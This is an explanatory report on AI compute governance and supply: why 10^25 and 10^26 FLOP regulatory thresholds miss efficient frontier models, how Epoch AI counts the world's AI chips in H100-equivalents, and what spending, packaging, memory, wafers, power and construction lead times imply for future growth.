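Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assumed more capable systems would come from larger pretraining runs. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP now misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that were at the capability frontier. If Epoch AI is right that most of the leading models from 2023 to 2025 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, the threshold would have missed those too. GPT-5 may also have been below it. The threshold does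 cover Grok 3, which newer models have surpassed.

Anthropic described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient. According to IT之家, he also said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation.

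A lower threshold would include the missing models, along with many others. The 33 models that Epoch AI counted above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 already included Inflection-2, from 2023, and several models that were never near the capability frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and warned that regulators might need to raise thresholds to keep the number of covered models manageable. That projection now looks high, because one leading developer has said that most of its recent models fall below the threshold.

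No single compute threshold can separate the most capable models from the rest if some of those models use less training compute than older, weaker ones. Heim and Koessler had already advised regulators to update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures. McCandlish would also consider a model's capabilities and how fast AI is accelerating research. Those are harder to measure before training starts, and the main advantage of a compute threshold was that compute could be estimated in advance.

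The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements that would monitor large clusters of AI chips. At 40% utilisation, training with 10^26 FLOP takes about 33,000 H100s running for 90 days, and 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,300. backslashN worries that developers outside such an agreement could soon train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match its successors.

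## How total AI compute is measured and how fast it has grown

Nobody publishes a list of the world's AI chips, so estimates of total compute start from revenue. Epoch AI estimates each chip maker's revenue from AI chips, divides it by the price of a chip to get the number sold, converts that number to H100-equivalents and adds up the makers' totals. By this count, the makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Published growth rates range from 2.3-fold to sixfold a year, mostly because they cover different periods.

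### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's sales are the best documented. Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases its estimate on the "compute" revenue that Nvidia reports every quarter, which excludes most networking equipment. This revenue came to $111.0 billion from February to October 2025, almost all of it from hardware. Nvidia doesn't consistently break the figure down by chip, so Epoch AI divides it using remarks from earnings calls. By late 2025, for example, the B300 brought in about two-thirds of the revenue from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Epoch AI takes prices from press reports and analysts.

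For the B300 in the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's data imply revenue of about $23.3 billion at an average price of $43,000:

$23.3 billion ÷ $43,000 ≈ 541,000 chips

541,000 chips × 2.53 H100-equivalents per chip ≈ 1.37 million H100-equivalents

The same calculation for every Nvidia chip in the data implies $39.5 billion of revenue that quarter. This roughly matches the average of $37 billion a quarter that Nvidia reported from February to October. The chip price is a large source of uncertainty. Epoch AI considers $38,000 to $49,000 plausible for the B300, so the same revenue could mean between 475,000 and 612,000 chips.

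The revenue-based estimates can also be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million older Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. (Huang's slide gave 6 million for Blackwell because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) The revenue method gives 4.3 million for Hopper and 2.54 million for Blackwell. Replacing both estimates with Huang's figures would add about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or less if the Blackwell chips missing from the revenue estimate were mostly a weaker version.

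Google needs a longer chain of reasoning. It designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their production. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, around 65% of it from custom AI chips, and Google accounted for perhaps 90% of that part. This gives Google's spending as about $12 billion. Nobody publishes TPU prices either, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's profit:

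price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make. At a 60% margin, Google would pay $12,500. The margin could plausibly be between 50% and 65%, which puts the price between $10,000 and $14,300 and changes the estimated number of chips accordingly.

Errors in estimates of Google's spending affect the estimate of total compute more than errors of the same size in Nvidia's revenue. Google pays roughly $5,000 per H100-equivalent for TPUv7s, while B300 buyers pay about $17,000, so a billion dollars of TPUv7s adds about three times as much compute as a billion dollars of B300s.

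The next table adds up the makers' figures for the same quarter as the B300 example. The figures are Epoch AI's estimates from January 2026, except for Amazon's row, which reflects a later correction.

| Chip maker | Main evidence | New compute, third quarter of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue and estimated prices | 2.37 million | 64% |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue and estimated production costs | 0.80 million | 21% |
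| Amazon | Amazon's statement of total deliveries | 0.22 million | 6% |
| AMD | Estimated share of its data-centre revenue | 0.20 million | 5% |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates of chip numbers | 0.13 million | 4% |

The Chinese company Cambricon would add less than 0.01 million.

### The weakest figures

Estimates for Huawei's Ascend chips depend entirely on outside analysts, who disagree. For the 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 units, Bernstein 350,000 and Bloomberg about 300,000. The US Commerce Department expected only 200,000 Ascend chips of all kinds, perhaps because it left out chips with imported parts. Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis most because its work is the most detailed, and it estimates 600,000.

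That choice makes the stated margin of error for Huawei look too narrow. Epoch AI estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's numbers, which also include 350,000 older 910B chips, would come to about 390,000 H100-equivalents, which is below that interval.

The largest known error in the count involved Amazon's Trainium chips. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but a month later Amazon put the figure at 1.4 million. The total is now fairly certain, but the number delivered each quarter is not. The number of older Amazon chips is also uncertain, with estimates for 2024 ranging from 200,000 to 1 million, and Epoch AI leaves out the new Trainium3.

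None of this changes the world total much. The Trainium2 correction removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 20 million total. Huawei's entire output for 2024 and 2025 was about the same amount. The estimates for Nvidia are more reliable, but Nvidia sells so much more that their mismatch with Huang's figures matters at least as much as either.

The count also leaves out some chips, including those made by Intel and Cerebras and the in-house chips of Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI thinks these probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute, which could still be more than Huawei and Amazon supply together. Leaving these chips out affects the growth rate only if their share is changing.

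### Why the growth rates differ

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of Nvidia chips | Since 2019 | 2.3× |
| New compute from all makers | 2022–2025 | 3.3× |
| New compute from all makers | 2023 | about 6× |
| New compute from all makers | Since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Stock of chips from all makers | 2025 | about 3× |

Most of the differences come from a single surge. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, just as Nvidia began selling the H100 in quantity, and demand for AI chips jumped. The table below compares third quarters in Epoch AI's data.

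| Third quarter | New compute, all makers (H100-equivalents) | Growth over a year | Nvidia only | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.07 million | | 0.07 million | |
| 2023 | 0.39 million | 5.3× | 0.34 million | 4.6× |
| 2024 | 1.36 million | 3.5× | 0.83 million | 2.4× |
| 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9× | 2.37 million | 2.9× |

(The figures for all makers in 2024 and 2025 include the old Trainium2 estimates, which makes them slightly too high.)

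Higher spending caused most of the surge. Nvidia's compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the year ending January 2023 to $38.9 billion the following year. The H100 also provided compute at a lower price than the A100, at about $31,000 per H100-equivalent compared with about $38,000.

The 3.3-fold rate (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) averages the surge with the slower growth before and after it, so it doesn't describe any of the three periods well.

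The published growth rate may also be slightly too low for the period it covers, because the first and last quarters in the data are incomplete. The last contains less than a month of Nvidia's sales. A line fitted without those two quarters rises 3.9-fold a year. Including them lowers the rate to 3.4-fold, close to the published figure.

Gaps in coverage, however, raise the measured growth rate. Data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, so part of that year's apparent growth comes from adding them to the count. Epoch AI expects the effect to be minimal, but the three companies made up roughly a quarter of new compute in its table for the first quarter of 2024. Counting only Nvidia and Google, again without the incomplete quarters, gives 3.6-fold growth a year.

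The 2.3-fold rate is an earlier Epoch AI estimate that covers only Nvidia, so it leaves out the growth of Google's and Amazon's own chips. It also includes the years before the surge, when growth was slow for at least part of the time. Nvidia's new compute rose only from 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022 to 77,000 in the fourth.

Juniewicz and You found that new compute has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is the best estimate of the current rate. The period starts after the surge and after data for the smaller makers begin. The estimate also agrees with figures for spending and prices. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing speed that a dollar buys has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Spending would have to grow about 70% a year to explain the rest, and this is roughly the rate at which capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies has been growing.

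The stock grew faster than new compute in 2025 because it was still catching up with the surge.

### The total in late 2026

If the cumulative number of H100-equivalents sold grows 2.5-fold during 2026, it will reach about 42 million by the end of September and 53 million by the end of December. Li's finding that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year gives the same September figure, since makers had sold about 16 million by September 2025 and 2.6 times that is about 42 million. The two calculations rely on much of the same sales data, so their agreement does little to confirm that they are accurate.

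Google's purchases grew at a similar rate. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The number of chips barely grew from about 780,000 a year earlier, but their combined computing power rose from 0.8 million to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips are much faster.

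### From chips sold to working chips

AI chips add to usable compute only once they are installed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The full delay between sale and use can be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, before the finished server reaches a data centre.

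Epoch AI estimates working compute as the total sold as of one or two quarters earlier. For the end of 2025, a one-quarter delay gives 16 million H100-equivalents and a two-quarter delay gives 12 million. This uncertainty is larger than any known error in the sales count. It could also affect the growth rate. If the delay shortened from two quarters to one within a single year, working compute would grow about 25% more than sales imply.

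Chip retirements affect the total much less when sales are growing this fast. Epoch AI expects chips to last three to six years, and everything sold before 2024 is only about 8% of the 20 million. If new compute grew only 1.3-fold a year and chips lasted four years, about 35% of the compute ever sold would already be out of service, so ignoring retirements would cause a serious overestimate.

### How many FLOP the world's chips deliver in a year

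Some working chips stand idle because they have failed or are between jobs, and the busy ones reach only part of their peak speed. Aggregate compute supply is therefore:

FLOP per year = average working stock × peak speed × seconds per year × fraction of time in use × utilisation

The average matters because the stock grows so much within a year. If it grows steadily from S₀ to S₁:

average stock = (S₁ − S₀) ÷ ln(S₁ ÷ S₀)

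The table uses a one-quarter installation delay and the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The 2026 column relies on the projected sales above.

| Step | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working at the start of the year (H100-equivalents) | 5 million | 16 million |
| Working at the end of the year | 16 million | 42 million |
| Average over the year | 9.5 million | 27 million |
| FLOP at peak speed all year | 3.0 × 10^29 | 8.4 × 10^29 |
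| In use 80% of the time | 2.4 × 10^29 | 6.7 × 10^29 |
| At 40% utilisation | 0.9 × 10^29 | 2.7 × 10^29 |

Using the stock at the end of 2025 for the whole year would overstate that year's supply by about 70%.

The assumption that chips are in use 80% of the time is ours, and 40% utilisation is typical of large training runs, not of all AI work. The last row therefore estimates how much computation the world's chips could deliver if their owners used them all for training. If chips are in use 60–90% of the time at 30–50% utilisation, the 2025 figure ranges from 5 × 10^28 to 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP. A six-month installation delay would lower it by about another 25%. If the chips used 8-bit numbers throughout, the figures in the last three rows would double.

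These uncertainties have little effect on the growth rate. If idle time and utilisation stay the same from year to year, they cancel out when one year's supply is divided by another's. But they affect the share of the supply that a training run uses. Comparing a run's actual FLOP with the supply at peak speed would make its share in 2025 look about a third of its true size.

### Counting clusters instead

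Researchers can also count computing clusters, using company announcements, satellite images and press reports. Epoch AI's dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware costs and power needs doubled each year. These rates imply that performance per dollar and per watt each improved about 1.25-fold a year.

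The 2.5-fold rate measures the growth of leading clusters, though it happens to match the recent growth in new compute. The world's total depends on the number of clusters as well as the size of the largest ones. If leading clusters grew 2.5-fold in a year while the world's stock tripled, each leading cluster would hold a smaller share of the total than its predecessor did.

The dataset is also incomplete, because it includes only clusters that researchers have heard about, and owners have reasons to keep some of them secret. The total for known clusters is therefore a lower limit on the world's compute, and it can grow simply because researchers find more clusters. Sales figures include chips in unannounced clusters, as long as the chip maker reports its revenue.

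Trainium2 is an example of how hard it is to estimate a total from known clusters. Epoch AI had good evidence, partly from satellite images, for about a million of these chips at two Amazon sites at the end of 2025. To estimate the rest, it had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at those sites, and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. Its current model uses this evidence to estimate a total of 1.9 million chips, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million is near the bottom of that interval. The count at the two sites was a sound minimum, and most of the error came from estimating the unobserved chips.

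Customs records are another source, and Epoch AI uses them to estimate which countries the chips end up in. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China.

### Why peak speed misstates inference capacity

An H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic. When a language model answers users, the bottleneck is usually the chip's memory instead, as SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* explains. To generate a token, the chip has to read every active parameter from memory, and each parameter then takes part in only about 2 FLOP. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If each parameter takes up one byte and the chip serves one user, it performs:

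3.35 × 10^12 parameters per second × 2 FLOP ≈ 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s

That is about 0.3% of its 8-bit peak. Operators raise this share by serving many users together, so that the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to all of them. The H100 would have to serve around 300 users at a time to reach its peak, but it also has to store a processed form of each conversation's text, and its memory may fill up first. AI agents take up more of this memory because they accumulate a lot of text over long tasks.

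More memory can increase a chip's output without making its arithmetic faster. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has only 80, yet Epoch AI counts them as equal. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200, but each counts as 2.53 H100s in the sales data. Buyers seem to value the difference, since they pay an estimated 10–20% more for the B300.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. By this index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

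The 4.6-fold increase in inference capacity is not comparable to the fivefold annual growth in training compute, although the figures are close. Pretraining processes many tokens at once and depends much more on arithmetic than inference does, so the extra inference capacity doesn't allow equally larger training runs. The supply of FLOP is the better measure to compare with training compute.

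## Why supply is projected to grow more slowly than training runs did

Frontier training runs grew fivefold a year partly because developers gave them more of the available chips and ran them for longer. The world's total supply has neither source of growth. The amount of new compute can rise only if buyers spend more on chips or if each dollar buys more computing speed:

growth in new compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

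Five of the largest data-centre builders (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) have raised their capital expenditure about 70% a year since the release of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. Estimates of the yearly gain in price-performance range from 30% to 49%. Together these imply growth in new compute of 2.2- to 2.5-fold a year:

1.7 × 1.30 = 2.2

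1.7 × 1.49 = 2.5

In Epoch AI's data, buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, 1.63 times as much as in 2024, and each dollar bought 1.68 times as much 8-bit computing speed. Multiplying these two ratios gives 2.7, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of how much new compute grew in 2025. All of these figures rest on one set of sales estimates, so the match only checks the arithmetic.

### What a dollar of chips buys

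*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the lower estimate of price-performance growth. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars, and fitted a trend to the results.

Price-performance rises in spurts, when buyers switch to a new generation of chips. It improved only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, while buyers spent mostly on H100s, and then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. The average is a poor forecast for any single year, but a longer comparison gives a similar figure. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, has about 200 times the performance of the P100, from 2016, at about 5.5 times the price, which is a 37-fold gain per dollar, or 49% a year.

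Both calculations probably overrate the B300. Epoch AI gives it 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100. Since a B300 sells for about $43,000 and an H100 for $26,000, a B300 would have to match 3.9 H100s to reach that figure, but the sales database counts it as 2.53. The higher rating seems to come from the chip's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. Refitting the quarterly data with the B300 at 2.53 shows performance per dollar growing about 40% a year, which is the better rate to use with H100-equivalents. With spending up 70% a year, this implies that new compute grows 2.4-fold a year.

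Buyers can also get more compute per dollar by switching to different chips. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. Part of the difference is Nvidia's profit margin, which Google avoids by designing its own chips. If more of the world's spending went to in-house chips, average price-performance would rise faster than chip technology improves, but both kinds of chip need the same scarce components.

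### What fivefold growth would cost

If price-performance improves 49% a year, spending must grow 5 ÷ 1.49 = 3.4-fold a year for new compute to grow fivefold. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year. The table starts from that amount.

| Growth in new compute per year | Growth in spending needed | Annual spending after two years |
|---|---|---|
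| 2.5× | 1.7× | $2.8 trillion |
| 3× | 2.0× | $4.1 trillion |
| 4× | 2.7× | $7.2 trillion |
| 5× | 3.4× | $11.3 trillion |

$11.3 trillion would be about a tenth of the world's annual output. If price-performance improved only 30% a year, fivefold growth would take almost $15 trillion.

Buyers have come close to this pace once, when spending on AI chips tripled from $39 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2024. A handful of very profitable companies could fund an extra $80 billion, but an extra $10 trillion would have to be diverted from the rest of the economy.

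Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, implies that spending on this scale could be worthwhile. In the model, more compute lets AI automate more tasks, automation speeds up economic growth, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to make a typical household as well off as possible over its lifetime. The planner may put more than 10% of world output into compute, and with the default settings it immediately invests 20%, or nearly $20 trillion a year.

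Epoch AI calls that last result unrealistic and advises against reading GATE's output as precise predictions. The model assumes that enough compute and innovation will eventually make every task automatable, and that AI can replace human workers without robots or other equipment. It also treats investor uncertainty as an optional setting, but real investors always face uncertainty and may lose their money if returns are smaller or come later than in the model.

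### How fast spending is growing

Spending has recently grown faster than the 70% trend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine US and Chinese companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60% (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) had forecast 79% growth for 2026.

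Forecasters expect spending to grow by a smaller percentage in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four US companies are likely to spend about $1 trillion, 37% more than the midpoint of their 2026 guidance. If spending rises 37–60% and price-performance 30–49%, new compute will grow 1.8- to 2.4-fold, slightly slower than it has since 2024.

The companies are running out of their own cash to invest. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* cites an Epoch AI analysis in which capital expenditure grew about 70% a year while the cash from operations that pays for it grew 23%. By the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta were each spending more than they took in. Over the preceding twelve months, the four companies in Fitzgerald's count still had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

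Further growth therefore depends more on lenders and shareholders. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds. Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. That conclusion is plausible for another year or two of 60% growth, but much less plausible for 240% growth.

Some of the increase in spending also goes to higher prices. AI servers need a lot of memory, and TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that contract prices for server memory will rise about 270% in 2026. TrendForce estimates that memory will take 47% of the major cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It forecast at the time that their total capital expenditure would grow 50% in 2027, which would leave them 9% less for everything else than in 2026.

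The 68% is hard to believe, because Google put about 35% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into data centres, leaving 65% for servers and networking equipment, including all the memory and AI chips. But even a much smaller rise would make spending figures overstate the growth of compute. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* forecasts that server revenue will rise 54% in 2026 and the number of servers only about 12%, with most of the growth coming from richer configurations and more expensive components. Richer configurations can include more AI chips per server, so inflation explains only part of the gap.

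If new compute grows 2.5-fold in 2026 while spending doubles, the average dollar will have bought only 1.25 times as much as in 2025.

### Packaging and memory

Manufacturing capacity limits the supply of AI chips, however much buyers are willing to spend. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. CoWoS, the usual packaging process, places the die and the stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them with dense wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM.

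Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they could make many more chips only if the suppliers expanded. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. HBM then became the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027.

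The next table shows TSMC's packaging capacity. Epoch AI compiled the figures up to 2025 from industry sources. The figures for 2026 and 2028 come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a Taiwanese news report. The figure for 2027 comes from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), which attributes it to market chatter.

| Year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year |
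|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | 1.9× |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | 1.5× |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3× |

Compute grows faster than the number of wafers because each generation of chips gets more speed out of the same area of silicon. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, puts this gain at 1.35-fold a year. With that gain, 1.9-fold annual growth in packaging allows 2.5-fold growth in compute, which is about what happened. From 2026 to 2028, the reported plans would increase wafers by only 1.4-fold a year, which would allow 1.9-fold growth in compute.

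TSMC may expand its plans again, but it can't do so quickly. Chen reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive still described packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

HBM also affects the spending side of the identity because it is the most expensive component. The four designers' component costs rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. TrendForce thinks HBM contract prices could rise another 70–140% in 2027.

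HBM cost the designers roughly $31 billion in 2025, about a sixth of what buyers paid for AI chips. If its price had doubled and the designers had passed on the whole increase, chips would have cost about 16% more. That would have cut a 40% gain in price-performance to about 21%.

TrendForce expects the combined supply of server memory and HBM, measured in bits, to grow only 27% in 2027. For compute to grow much faster than that, memory makers would have to switch more production to HBM, or chip designers would have to use less memory per unit of computing speed. Designers have some room to do this, since the B300 has about 114 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, while the original H100 had 80. But less memory would limit how many AI agents the chips could run.

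### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC makes logic dies for AI chips on production lines that also make chips for phones and PCs. AI chips used only about 12% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2025, so AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new factories.

In 2025, Dean thought it very unlikely that wafer supply would limit AI chip production within three years. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would use no more than about 40% of wafer capacity by 2027. After that, he expected wafer limits to slow growth in chip production from 1.65x to 1.25x a year, because TSMC was expanding its capacity by only about 15% a year.

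The production lines filled up sooner than that forecast might suggest. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports shortages of TSMC's two most advanced types of wafer and of packaging in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's chairman said in July that the shortage of advanced capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined (TechNews, *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景*, 2026).

AI chips can take up a larger share of a production line even when it is full. If their use of wafers grew 1.65-fold a year from 12% of capacity in 2025, and total capacity grew 15% a year, their share would reach 25% in 2027 and about half in 2029. They would use all the capacity by about 2031, or by 2029 if their use of wafers doubled every year. Wafers would become more expensive well before then, since phone makers would have to give up chips that they can sell.

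### Data centres and power

Because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, most of the large sites that will open in 2028 are already planned or under construction. Fitzgerald reports that in October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

Newer chips use less electricity for the same computing speed. In Dean's forecast, the power needed per H100-equivalent, including the rest of the data centre, falls from 1,000 watts in 2024 to 550 watts in 2027, or about 18% a year. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, its power needs still double:

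2.5 × 0.82 = 2.05

On the current trend, makers will have sold 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. At Dean's figure for that year of 700 watts each, these would need 37 gigawatts. Two more years of doubling would bring this to about 155 gigawatts.

That is hard to reconcile with official energy forecasts. The International Energy Agency projects that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, will use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts, according to *Supply Capacity Model* (2026), an automated analysis from the same project as *Historical Baseline*. If AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year, AI chips running at 70% of full power would need that much by the end of 2028. Either the agency's projection is much too low or AI compute will grow more slowly than that.

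### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI has argued, using figures from mid-2025, that growth in a company's compute will slow as its projects become larger. Investors don't know what a thousandfold expansion would earn, so they won't pay for it all at once. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for roughly a tenfold expansion, see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to pay for another expansion.

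Before each tenfold increase in investment, developers have to wait at least as long as the lead time, which runs from planning a project to releasing the model. Lead times grow with the size of the investment, so each increase takes longer than the last.

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
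| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises about 10,000-fold and lead time grows by four to five years, or about one year for each tenfold increase in investment.

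Most of the evidence comes from individual projects. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 A100s to one of its clusters. The data-centre company Crusoe planned to take two years to reach 1.2 gigawatts at its site in Abilene, Texas. Chipmaking machines from ASML, the main supplier, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and chipmakers then have to install them and reduce the share of faulty chips. TSMC's plant in Arizona was expected to take about three years to build, and permits can add more time.

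OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made its calculation, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. The longer lead times move Epoch AI's estimate to about 2035, which implies growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. This argument applies to a company's total compute, and Epoch AI thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers devoted more of their chips to them.

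Epoch AI is itself uncertain about the length of the delay. It also mentions eight months for each tenfold increase and says four months is plausible. It acknowledges that investors may not need to wait for sales figures if better benchmarks or scaling laws let them predict a model's economic value. Builders can also work faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a company can apply for permits before it has the money. A government crash programme, robots or AI planning tools could shorten the wait further, though Epoch AI considers the effects of automation very speculative.

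Events since then have mostly gone against a slowdown. In its article, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but its dashboard now gives January 2028. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Companies also commit money well before they see the returns. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion.

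The table's construction times still give good reason to doubt that supply could suddenly start growing fivefold. A chip factory that a company decides to build today would add nothing to output before about 2030. The argument's claim that investors will wait for results between steps is weaker.

### How the projections compare

| Projection | Method | Growth in compute per year | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
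| Dean, April 2025 | Chip efficiency × chip production | 2.25× to the end of 2027 | 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Spending × price-performance | 2–3× | Growth in 2026 similar to 2025 |
| *Supply Capacity Model*, May 2026 | Lowest of several limits | 1.8–1.9× to 2030, then about 1.25–1.3× | 118 million H100-equivalents in 2030 |
| *GATE*, March 2025 | Investment that makes households best off | Depends on the settings | Over 10% of world output invested in compute |

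Dean's forecast is the easiest to check because more than half of the period it covers has passed. He multiplied the 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency by 1.65-fold yearly growth in chip production, which he took to be limited by packaging and HBM. He expected packaging and HBM capacity to double every year, but used a lower rate for chip production because newer chips are harder to make. The last column below gives Epoch AI's estimates up to 2025, followed by projections based on sales continuing to grow 2.5-fold a year.

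| End of year | Dean's forecast (millions of H100-equivalents) | Estimate or current trend (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | 53 |
| 2027 | 100 | 137 |

So far the forecast has been too low. If makers have sold 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, they will need to sell only 47 million in 2027 to reach Dean's 100 million. That is 1.4 times their 2026 sales, so the forecast could come true even if growth slowed sharply. Spending above Dean's estimate is one likely reason the forecast has been too low. Dean expected AI data centres to cost $600 billion in 2026, while TrendForce's nine companies alone are spending $957 billion, though not all of it on AI.

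Epoch AI's outlook from May 2026 assumes that spending keeps growing about 70% a year and that chips become about 30% more cost-effective. It doesn't model factories or power plants, so it wouldn't reflect a shortage until prices or spending changed. Epoch AI has since seen some signs that sales growth is slowing further, but notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

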